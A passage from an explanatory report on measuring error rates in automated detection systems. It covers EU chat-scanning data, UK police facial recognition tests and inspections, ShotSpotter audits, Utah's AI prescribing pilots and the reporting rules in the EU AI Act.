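Whether a lack of warning signs is reassuring depends on how likely the data were to contain any. Its strength as evidence is a ratio:

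chance of no warning signs if scanning is proportionate / chance of no warning signs if it is not

Suppose a proportionate system would never produce warning signs in the data. If a disproportionate system would produce them half the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.5, so finding none doubles the odds that the system is proportionate. If it would produce them only one time in 20, the ratio is 1 / 0.95, and finding none raises the odds by about 5 percent.

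The Commission's data are much closer to the second case. Warning signs might include many innocent people reported to the police, few children found because of scanning, or a less intrusive method that worked as well. Meta's error rate depends on who appeals, and most countries could not say which children police had found through scanning. The companies gave the Commission no information on whether they had used the least intrusive technology, although the law required them to. The Commission reached the same conclusion in 2023, in almost the same words and from data with similar gaps.

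Breyer is therefore right that "no indications" is a weak finding, and right about who has to make the case, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on privacy to be necessary and proportionate. But he overstates his objection when he says the Commission inferred from poor data alone that the law "must be good". Removing abuse images is a benefit even if nobody is convicted, and no error rate could settle how much privacy that benefit is worth. Better data could at least show how many innocent people's messages reviewers open and how many children police would not otherwise have found.

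He also warns that Yubo's error rates mean thousands of innocent users are flagged and perhaps wrongly reported to the police. It is plausible that thousands are flagged. If all 7,720 of Yubo's cases in 2023 began with an automatic flag, and 20 percent of all flags were wrong, there were about 1,900 false flags in addition to those cases. But moderators took no action on the false flags, so they are poor evidence of false reports to the police.

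### The lapse of April 2026 and the new law

On 19 December 2025, three weeks after the report, the Commission proposed extending the exemption from April 2026 to April 2028. Parliament first backed a shorter extension, to August 2027, by 458 votes to 103 (European Interest, *Parliament supports extending voluntary online child sexual abuse rules*). Talks with the Council failed on 16 March 2026 (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*, 2026). Ten days later Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228 (eucrim, *CSAM Regulation*), and the exemption expired after 3 April. The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations (Agence Europe, *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*).

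The Council gave final approval on 23 July 2026 to a replacement that restores the lapsed framework, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). The replacement applies until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, so apps such as WhatsApp and Signal are exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

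The 2026 gap of nearly four months could provide better evidence than the Commission had in 2025. There was an earlier gap from January to August 2021. NCMEC sent EU countries about 556,000 reports that year and 1.5 million in 2022, and the Commission attributed much of the difference to the pause in scanning. This suggests that the number of reports depends heavily on scanning, but it doesn't show how many children are identified because of scanning. To estimate that, countries could compare the number of children identified from reports made before, during and after the 2026 gap. They would need to record which report led to each identification, allow for the time investigations take, and know which companies had stopped scanning.

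The new law may not produce much better figures on errors. *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) again requires companies to report false positives but not misses. It also requires the Commission to draw up a new standard form, which the Commission could use to make every company calculate its error rate in the same way.

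Negotiations on permanent rules continue. A round in late September ended without a deal, according to *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (Breyer, 2026). *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes a leaked German diplomatic cable from November on the remaining dispute. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, while Parliament wants searches only for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance.

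The companies' error rates, though flawed, are relevant to that choice. About 1 percent of Google's flags for known images were wrong, compared with 13 to 20 percent of Yubo's flags for new images and grooming. Allowing searches for new material would probably lead reviewers to open more innocent people's messages for each case they confirm. Those searches could also uncover ongoing abuse, which checking against a list of known images cannot do. The negotiators are due to meet again on 8 December 2026.

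## Tests with known answers and random samples

The data on message scanning and police cameras leave out most of what the software missed. To count misses, evaluators need either test cases with known answers or a random sample of real cases that people check afterwards.

### A laboratory test of the Police National Database

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar custody photographs. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

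The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software, which comes from the company Cognitec, and the government published the results in December 2025. According to the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), it used several kinds of photographs, including selfies, of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. It also used a test database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from Asian, Black and white groups.

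The laboratory measured recall by adding a custody-style photograph of each volunteer to the database and running 3,513 searches with the volunteers' other photographs. It measured false positives by running 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own photograph left out of the database, so any candidate the software returned was wrong.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. However, it also returns candidates when the person isn't in the database. In the next table, the false positive rate is the share of searches for an absent person that returned at least one candidate.

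| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black faces was more than 100 times the rate for white faces. The white figure seems to rest on a single volunteer, so the exact ratio is very uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The rate for Black men was only 0.4 percent, so the problem mostly affected Black women. At 0.9 there were no false positives for any group, but recall was 98 percent for Asian faces, 91 percent for white faces and 87 percent for Black faces.

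A false positive in this kind of search puts an innocent person from the database on a list of possible suspects, usually someone of the same sex and ethnic group as the person police are looking for. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also estimated who would appear on those lists if the pictures police searched had the same ethnic mix as arrests. Black and Asian people would make up 17.5 percent of the people in those pictures but, at a threshold of 0.7, 56 percent of the wrong top candidates. The real imbalance may be smaller, because white suspects would have more lookalikes in a database that contained more white people.

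The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test database, so a search at the same threshold would return wrong candidates much more often.

### When the police and the regulator learned of the bias

Police had been searching the database by face for a decade before these results came out, and ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. Counts of searches, or of searches that returned a candidate, do not show how many candidates were wrong or which groups they came from. Wilding and Boffey write in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the searches by November 2025. Nobody knows, however, how many people police questioned after a wrong match.

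Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women than men, and police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. They ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later.

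At 25,000 searches a month, that means the number with a possible match fell from about 14,000 to 3,500. The forces treated the lost matches as lost leads, but many of those matches were probably wrong. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 loses only about 7 percent of the correct matches. The forces may still have been partly right, because security camera stills are often much worse than the test photographs, and a high threshold could reject more of their correct matches. Checking a random sample of the lost matches would have helped settle the question.

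The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, heard of the bias only in late November 2025, about 14 months after the police chiefs. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match, and that police look for other evidence before acting. These checks should catch many errors, but the laboratory tested only the software. The Home Office has asked the police inspectorate to examine how officers use the results.

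The Home Office and police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold, but the Home Office says recall is over 99 percent at the setting police use. In the laboratory's test, recall was that high only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where the differences between groups were large.

### American tests of newer software

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs continuing tests of face recognition software that companies submit. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned supplier, reports that its software came first in every category of police photograph search in the latest results, including searches of a gallery of 12 million people. The software made over 40 percent fewer errors on visa and border photographs than the company's 2025 entry.

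These results are relevant to Britain because Idemia also makes the software that will replace Cognitec's. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the replacement, recall was 100 percent and there was no significant difference between groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

A first-place ranking or a 40 percent improvement doesn't show the error rate. Errors could have fallen from 1 percent to 0.6 percent or from 0.1 percent to 0.06 percent, and the difference matters to a police force that runs 25,000 searches a month. NIST reports false matches and misses by sex and region of birth. It also separates searches without a threshold, which suit detectives reviewing a list of candidates, from searches with one, which suit automated uses such as boarding an aircraft. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that misses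 depend strongly on photo quality, so a low miss rate on good photographs may not hold for those taken on a dark street.

### Volunteers on the watchlist

The Metropolitan Police knew from NIST's results that their software performed well, but wanted to know how well it would work in police use. In July and August 2022, the National Physical Laboratory sent 405 volunteers past police cameras during five real deployments, four in London and one in Cardiff.

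Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, explains how the volunteers made it possible to count misses. Each wore a badge with a barcode and walked past the cameras repeatedly, and scans of the badges produced a log of about 4,000 passes. The volunteers were not on the live watchlist, because alerts for them would have interrupted the police. Instead, the laboratory saved the video and later ran it against a watchlist that included them:

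recall = passes the software recognised / passes in the log

To measure false alerts, the laboratory ran the video again without the volunteers' photographs on the list. It used a list of 178,000 custody photographs, because more photographs mean more lookalikes and a test on a normal list might produce no false alerts. At a threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of passes. False alerts rise roughly in proportion to the size of the list, so the laboratory could scale this result down to 0.017 percent for a list of 10,000.

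The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), published in March, reports a test of the software that Essex Police use. The laboratory replayed the same video for this test. The next table compares both results with those from London's early trials, which used older software.

| | London's early trials | Metropolitan Police software, 2022 | Essex software, 2026 |
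|---|---|---|---|
| Watchlist | 2,000 to 4,000 | 10,000 | 18,000 |
| Recall | 72% | 89% | 89% |
| False alerts | 1 in 1,000 passes | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,700 |

A force can get a useful estimate of recall with far fewer volunteers. About 150 independent passes would measure a recall of 89 percent to within five percentage points. Twenty passes would be too few, since 18 recognitions out of 20 could come from a recall anywhere between 68 and 99 percent.

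### Filling in London's missing cell

These results make it possible to estimate how many people on the watchlist London's cameras missed in 2024–25. The force used a threshold of 0.64, at which Mansfield found recall of 79 percent. The cameras raised 2,067 true alerts, so:

people on the watchlist who passed = 2,067 / 0.79 ≈ 2,620

That implies about 550 misses. The estimate assumes that wanted people are as easy to recognise as volunteers. If true recall were only 50 percent, the cameras would have missed as many people as they found.

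London's true alerts per face fell by more than half after the force raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.64. In the test, with the same camera settings, recall was 85 percent at 0.6 and 79 percent at 0.64. That difference would reduce true alerts by only about 7 percent, so most of the fall probably had other causes, such as where the police put the cameras.

For false alerts, however, London's own records are better evidence than the test. The software raised no false alerts at a threshold of 0.64 in about 4,000 passes. By the rule of three, this shows only that the rate for a watchlist of London's size is below about one in 15,000. The police scanned over three million faces and found a rate of one in 315,000.

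The test is also weak evidence that the software treats ethnic groups equally. Mansfield found no statistically significant difference in false alerts at a threshold of 0.6, which is the basis for POST's statement that the analysis found no difference between groups. But only seven volunteers set off false alerts at that threshold, four of them Asian, three Black and none white. White people made up 42 percent of the volunteers, so if all groups were equally at risk, the chance that none of the seven would be white is about 2 percent. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence of a difference, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the data. At 0.56, though, where there were more false alerts to compare, Black volunteers had significantly more than others.

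The Essex software shows the same pattern. At a threshold of 55, three volunteers set off seven false alerts, too few to compare groups. At 50, the difference between groups was significant. With a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory expects about one false alert for every 375 passes by Black women, well above the limit of one in 1,000 that police guidance suggests.

### Why laboratory and street results differ

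Cambridge University's evaluation put the Essex software's recall at just over 50 percent, although the evaluators used the same threshold of 55. Different cameras, crowds or watchlist photographs could have contributed to the large gap.

Such conditions affected recall in the 2022 video. Recall was 91 percent when the street was quiet and 85 percent when more than 70 people a minute walked towards the camera. On the busiest day, it was 77 percent for volunteers under 170 centimetres and 91 percent for taller ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of the shorter volunteers. In Cardiff the temperature reached 33°C and the cameras failed. Recall was much lower with the replacement camera until the laboratory adjusted the software's settings.

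Some features of the test probably made recognition easier than it is in police work. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were recent and high-quality, while a wanted person's photograph may be years old. The laboratory also asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, whereas a wanted person may hide their face on purpose. However, the saved video was compressed, which may have made recognition harder than on a live feed.

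Covert tests at borders come closer to real conditions, because the officers don't know that a test is taking place.

### How many unflagged cases to check

Planted cases measure only how well a system handles the kinds of cases the testers thought of. A random sample of real cases can reveal kinds of misses nobody expected, but it has to be very large when misses are rare.

Suppose a system should have flagged one in every 100,000 cases that it left unflagged. By the rule of three, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 of those unflagged cases at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one miss. At one minute per case, that would take 5,000 hours, or about three years for one person.

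Finding one miss is also not enough to estimate the rate, because the uncertainty depends on the number of misses found. With 100 misses, the estimate would be accurate to within about 20 percent, but reviewers would have to check 10 million cases to find that many.

Reviewers can save most of this work if the system scores each case, because unflagged cases just below the threshold are more likely to be misses. For example, a system might leave 10 million cases unflagged, 100 of which are misses. If 90 of those misses are among the 100,000 unflagged cases with the highest scores, reviewers can find them by checking only 1% of the unflagged cases.

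| | Just below the threshold | All other unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged cases | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| True misses | 90 | 10 |
| Cases checked | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Misses found | 18 | 0 |
| Weight | 5 | 495 |
| Estimated misses | 90 | 0 |

Reviewers would need to check only about 3,300 cases just below the threshold to have a 95 percent chance of finding a miss. But the 40,000 checks in the table are not a representative sample of all 10 million cases, so applying their miss rate of 18 in 40,000 to every case would give 4,500 misses, 45 times the true number.

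Weights correct for this by scaling each group's result up to its full size, as in the correction for verification bias:

estimated misses = 18 × (100,000 / 20,000) + 0 × (9,900,000 / 20,000) = 90

The estimate is close to the true figure of 100, but the second group is still a weak point. Finding no misses in 20,000 checks is compatible with up to about 1,480 misses among the other 9.9 million cases. A system may give a very low score to a case that should score high, such as hate speech in a language it handles badly, so reviewers should always check some low-scoring cases. A single miss among them would add 495 to the estimate and be a good reason to check more.

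### Utah's plan for AI prescriptions

A pilot in Utah gradually reduces the share of decisions that people check. Since October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne creams and other topical treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
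- In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards, every day.
- In the third stage, a doctor reviews a sample of prescriptions each week.

The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Its order makes sense because doctors can stop common errors before they harm anyone. If the doctor finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate is probably below 3 percent. If the doctor finds none in 500, the rate is probably below 0.6 percent. But a dangerous error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions would have only about a 40 percent chance of appearing among those 500.

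Cost is a strong reason to move to sampling. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month. If a doctor's review cost $6, checking one prescription would cost more than that monthly fee.

The size of the sample also matters. In another Utah pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10 percent. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the early checks differently, as live review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. If there were ten dangerous errors, a 10 percent random sample would have a 35 percent chance of missing all of them. Doctors could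 reduce that risk by checking more of the renewals for drugs where a mistake would do the most harm, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

A sample of prescriptions also can't show how often the system wrongly turns patients away. To measure that, doctors would have to review some of the patients who asked for treatment and received none.

### When reviewers disagree or make mistakes

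Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations. That is encouraging, but the agreement rate doesn't measure how often the system was right. Two doctors may choose different creams for the same patient without either making a mistake. A doctor who sees the system's choice first may also approve a treatment they would not have chosen. The check would be more independent if doctors wrote their own prescriptions for some patients before seeing the system's.

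Reviewers' mistakes matter most when misses are rare. Suppose reviewers check 300,000 unflagged posts, three of which are real misses, and wrongly call one harmless post in 1,000 a violation. They will count about 300 harmless posts as misses, and the estimated miss rate will be about 100 times too high. A second reviewer who judges each apparent miss without knowing the first reviewer's answer would remove most of these errors.

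Even the laboratory's test of face matching needed this kind of check. The laboratory had to make sure that none of the custody photographs from police files showed a volunteer, because a match would then have been correct. Mansfield reports that staff investigated six suspiciously strong matches and removed four people's photographs from the database as a result.

### Privacy

Random samples suit prescriptions much better than street cameras. A doctor can review a patient's file, but police delete the faces that raise no alert. To check a sample of those faces, a force would have to keep them and identify people it has no reason to suspect. The laboratory also had no way to know whether any matches between the roughly 130,000 passers-by in its video and the custody photographs were correct, so it ignored them.

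The drawback would be even greater for private messages, where reviewers would have to open about 299,999 innocent files to find one missed abuse image in 300,000. To test software that looks for copies of known images, a company could instead add the fingerprints of harmless pictures to its list and send those pictures between its own accounts. This would measure recall for known images without opening anyone's messages, but it wouldn't measure recall for new images or grooming.

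### Software that changes after the test

A test result applies to one version of the software at one threshold. The Police National Database uses a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The laboratory was right to test the old version, because that is the one police use. Grother, who works on NIST's tests, lists using old algorithms as a risk in a field where accuracy keeps improving.

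Saved video makes it easy to test each new version under the same conditions, as the laboratory did with Essex's software. But all five days of filming in 2022 were bright and sunny, so replaying the footage can't show how the software performs in rain or winter darkness.

Regular random samples can detect changes that a single test can't, though small samples take longer to reveal them. If a doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent, the doctor will see, on average, one extra error every five weeks.

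## Audits and inspections of police systems

Laboratory tests can measure how often software recognises a face, but not what officers do with the result. Outsiders have studied that by watching officers at work, matching alerts to police records and reviewing case files.

### Two researchers in the control room

London's police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) watched the last six tests from beginning to end, in Stratford, Soho and Romford, and describe them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*. They attended briefings, sat with the officers who monitored the cameras and followed each alert to its outcome.

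The cameras raised 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray left out one repeat and three that came before officers were in position to respond. Of the other 42, officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop 26 people, four of whom they lost in the crowd. They checked the identity of the remaining 22 and found that the system had identified eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

These 42 alerts can produce very different error rates:

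| What counts as an error | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any alert that an identity check did not confirm | 34 / 42 | 81% |
| A wrong match, among people whose identity officers checked | 14 / 22 | 64% |
| An alert that officers rejected on seeing the photographs | 16 / 42 | 38% |
| An alert that an identity check proved wrong | 14 / 42 | 33% |

The journalist Tony Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, used the 81 percent figure. Fussey and Murray say more cautiously that eight matches were "verifiably correct", and that nobody can know whether the system was right about the 20 people whose identity officers never checked. The true share of false alerts was therefore between 33 and 81 percent, and probably near the top of that range, since some of the rejected matches paired a man with a woman.

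The third definition comes from researchers who evaluated similar trials in South Wales. It is the least useful of the four because it would count the 14 people officers wrongly stopped as correct matches.

Police calculated the error rate for London's early facial recognition trials by dividing false alerts by faces scanned, which gave about one in 1,000. If 34 of about 42 alerts were false and about 34,000 people walked past, it would be correct to report an error rate of either 81 percent of alerts or 0.1 percent of faces scanned.

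According to Thompson, the force attacked the findings of a report it had commissioned. But Fussey and Murray say that an outside research project paid for their work, and that the force chose not to respond when they sent it a draft. The dispute has little bearing on accuracy today, since false alerts have fallen below 1 percent of alerts in London.

### What the case-by-case record adds

The study is still useful for its tables, which list each alert in Soho and Romford with its similarity score and outcome. The alert threshold was 0.55. Officers checked 17 identities in those four tests, and all six matches that scored above 0.60 were right. Of the 11 that scored 0.60 or less, nine were wrong. A slightly higher threshold would have prevented all nine mistaken stops and lost two of the eight correct matches. Seventeen cases are too few to set a policy on, but the total number of alerts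 would not have shown this pattern.

The tables also show that arrests can be a poor measure of accuracy. There were eight correct matches and eight arrests after alerts, but they were not the same eight people. The system misidentified one person, whom officers arrested after finding that they were wanted for something else. It correctly matched another, but officers let them go because the watchlist was out of date and they were no longer wanted.

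Officers were supposed to catch the software's mistakes. They accepted the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong. At one briefing, an officer had told colleagues that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Officers rejected more alerts in later tests, sometimes wrongly. In Romford, the control room dismissed a match, but officers on the street stopped the person anyway and found that the match was correct.

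Those street officers had handheld devices that showed them alerts when the control room saw them, along with weaker matches below the threshold. In the last test, the officers themselves decided to stop someone at least five times, and were right twice. In the other three cases, the control room had already discarded the match. A force could truthfully report that trained staff reviewed every alert without revealing that officers sometimes acted before the review was over or against its result.

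### How a gunshot detector becomes 97 percent accurate

Gunshot detection is harder to audit because often nobody can establish afterwards whether an alert was right. The best-known system, ShotSpotter, uses microphones on buildings and street lights. A bang reaches each microphone at a slightly different time, and software uses the differences to work out where it came from. The software also classifies the sound as a gunshot or something else, and company staff listen to the recording before alerting the police.

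In 2021 the company was advertising 97 percent accuracy, a figure that Edgeworth Analytics, a consultancy it had hired, had checked. The calculation relied on police customers to report errors. If a police force did not report a mistake, the alert counted as correct:

claimed accuracy = 1 − (true error rate × share of errors that police report)

If police reported every error, an accuracy rate of 97 percent based on their reports would mean that 3 percent of alerts were wrong. If they reported half, 6 percent were wrong, and if they reported one in ten, 30 percent were. Officers have good reason not to report many errors, because when they find nothing at a street corner, they usually cannot tell whether a gunman or a firework set off the alert.

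Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted by 1619 Education, objected that prosecutors use the company's method as evidence against defendants even though nobody has independently evaluated it. The consultancy's check of the arithmetic could not answer that objection, because the errors missing from the police reports would also be missing from the check.

### Alerts matched to police records

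The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examines whether alerts led police to evidence of a shooting. It covers every alert from January 2020 to May 2021 and combines the emergency centre's alert records with police records of what officers found and whom they stopped. The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime* reports that 9.1 percent of the 50,176 alerts led to evidence of a gun crime, and that 1,056, or 2.1 percent, appeared to lead directly to a stop.

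New York City's comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, published a similar study in June 2024. In eight sampled months of 2022 and 2023, police confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of alerts as shootings. In June 2023 they responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, found 47 to be unfounded and could not settle the other 771. The system's precision that month depends almost entirely on what one assumes about the 771:

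| Treatment of unconfirmed alerts | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All were false | 122 / 940 | 13% |
| Leave them out | 122 / 169 | 72% |
| All were real shots | 893 / 940 | 95% |

The last row uses a method like the company's and comes close to its 97 percent figure. Because a shooting with a victim or spent cartridges is much easier to confirm than a false alarm, the middle row is no better justified than the others, even though it looks like a sensible compromise.

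ShotSpotter's reply to the Chicago audit was that finding no evidence does not prove there was no shot. That is true. A revolver leaves no cartridge cases behind, people pick them up, and a bullet may land where nobody looks. But the reply can be tested, at least roughly:

precision = share of alerts with evidence / share of real shots after which officers find evidence

If Chicago's officers find evidence after half of all real shots, about 18 percent of the alerts were real, and if they find it after a quarter, about 36 percent were. For 97 percent of the alerts to be real, officers would have to find no evidence after more than nine in ten real shots. The city could estimate how often officers find evidence by taking shots recorded by security cameras and counting how often officers sent to the scene found any.

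Even the 9.1 percent is not strictly a minimum, because officers who go to investigate a firework may come across someone with an illegal gun. The arrests in Soho were misleading for the same reason.

The audit is better evidence about usefulness than about accuracy. *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* (Babwin, 2021) reports that Chicago had spent tens of millions of dollars on the system and that police called it critical to fighting gun violence. If nine out of ten alerts give detectives nothing to work with, the police's claim is weak, whether or not the alerts were for real gunshots. The system could still be worth having if it brings help to wounded people sooner, but showing that would require data on response times and survival.

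Staff at the Chicago Office of Inspector General also read officers' written reasons for stops and found that some officers had treated an area's history of frequent alerts as one ground for suspecting people they met there. False alerts can therefore cause harm long after officers leave the scene, and a count of stops tied to individual alerts omits that harm. The office's summary of the report describes the analysis as descriptive, and the office made no recommendations.

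### The inspectorate opens the files

The Home Office answered the laboratory's findings of bias in the Police National Database's software by pointing to human checks, and asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to carry out an inspection. The inspectors' report, published on 11 November 2026, covers searches of stored photographs by police forces in England and Wales and by the National Crime Agency, but not live cameras.

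Police made 291,341 such searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74 percent (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-matching software. The share is a poor measure of accuracy, since some of those searches may have returned only the wrong people, but it suggests that police are not using the stricter threshold of 2024, which had cut the share to 14 percent.

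The inspectors found that human checks on retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches were sometimes missing. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some investigators did not look for enough other evidence before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. Some users also uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, which make a reliable match less likely.

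These findings weaken the government's answer to the laboratory. A wrong match does harm when the software suggests the wrong person and nobody corrects it:

chance of wrongful action = chance of a wrong match × chance that officers fail to correct it

Human review can reduce the total harm without reducing the disparity between groups. Suppose the software wrongly suggests people from one group ten times as often as people from another. If officers correct nine in ten errors for both groups, far fewer people are harmed, but people in the first group are still harmed ten times as often.

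Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes one such failure. Police arrested a man named Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away and took him into custody, even though he offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime. His photograph was in the system only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. He now has a second police photograph and fears that it will lead to more false matches. The inspectors found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposes more people to that risk.

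Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But CaraComp lists missing records among the inspectors' findings, and Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch says people could become suspects without learning why. A force that keeps no record of a search will struggle to connect it with a wrongful arrest.

Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said police were committed to using the technology responsibly and was pleased that the inspectors had recognised its "exciting possibilities". Kathryn Stone, the inspector responsible, called for a clearer legal framework and stronger national standards. Fussey, who had watched London's officers defer to the software seven years earlier, pointed out that the law already requires meaningful human scrutiny.

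### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office audited forces to see whether they handled personal data lawfully. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (March 2026) discusses Essex Police's live cameras and Leicestershire Police's searches of stored images. Essex had paused its cameras before the audit because of possible problems with accuracy and bias. The force's published totals had given little sign of such problems, with a single false match and overall accuracy of 99.9997 percent.

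By August the regulator had results from five forces. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that it found compliance "inconsistent overall". Forces needed clearer senior oversight, better training, and records of where images came from and who received them. They also needed to check their systems' accuracy and reduce the risk of bias. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* adds that compliance was better for live cameras than for searches of stored images.

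That difference matters to legislators because most of the public argument and published figures concern live cameras. Unlike a camera van on a high street, a search on an office computer goes unseen unless someone records it.

Police Scotland has never used live facial recognition, but it searches stored images in the Police National Database and in a national database of child abuse images. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's joint assurance review of retrospective facial search concluded that these searches were lawful and ethical, and that they save officers from comparing photographs by hand. It also found that the force held almost no data on how it used the searches. Lawyers can judge from statutes and policies whether a search is lawful, but without a record of searches and outcomes, nobody can tell whether the searches found the right people or how many wrong ones they suggested.

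### Small samples and missing files

Close observation is slow, so it covers few cases. Eight of the 22 people stopped were correctly matched. Even if the cases were independent, that result is compatible with a long-run share of correct matches anywhere from 17 to 59 percent. The officers in London also knew that researchers were watching and may have been more careful than usual.

Inspectors can read more cases, but a phrase such as "a small number of cases" is hard to use unless they also report how many files they read and how they chose them. Suppose inspectors read the files for a random 200 of last year's 216,000 searches with a possible match, and found five in which officers had acted without other evidence. The rate would be 2.5 percent, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 5.7 percent, or about 1,800 to 12,400 cases nationally. If the inspectors had instead picked files that looked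 suspicious, the five cases would show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

An auditor also depends on what officers wrote down. Chicago's count of 1,056 stops includes only those that the records tied to an alert. The true number may be higher, because officers may have stopped people in response to an alert without recording it. Poor records can even make a force look better. An inspector who finds no note of other enquiries cannot always tell whether the officer made none or failed to record them, and may give the officer the benefit of the doubt.

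The largest gap in these audits is the number of wanted people the systems miss. Fussey and Murray could follow up an alert, but they could not trace a wanted person who walked by without triggering one. In England and Wales, about 76,000 searches last year returned no possible match, and some of those suspects must have been in the database.

Auditors could find some of these misses by starting from cases that police solved in another way. If DNA later identified a burglar whose photograph was already on file, the auditor could check whether the earlier face search had suggested him. For gunshot detection, auditors could start from shooting victims treated in hospital and count how many of the shootings set off no alert. Both checks would give a rough estimate of recall for known crimes. They would work only if the force had kept records of searches that found nothing, and forces have even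 less reason to keep those than records of their successes.

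## What reporting laws require, and what an adequate report would contain

Inspectors can check only what a force has written down, and forces have little reason to record their failures unless a law makes them. The laws on biometric systems and online platforms mostly require totals, and some require very few.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, police may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can rely on these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use.

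Police must notify two national regulators of every use. The regulators report each year to the European Commission, which publishes totals. The only figures the Act names for these reports are the number of decisions on requests for approval and their results.

American wiretap reports also count approvals, but a wiretap usually targets one suspect's phone, while cameras looking for one suspect may scan 50,000 other people. A country that reports ten camera approvals could have scanned 10,000 faces or 10 million. Since 1968, Congress has also required prosecutors to report roughly how many people's communications investigators intercepted and how often those communications were incriminating. That is more detail than the AI Act requires as a minimum for live cameras.

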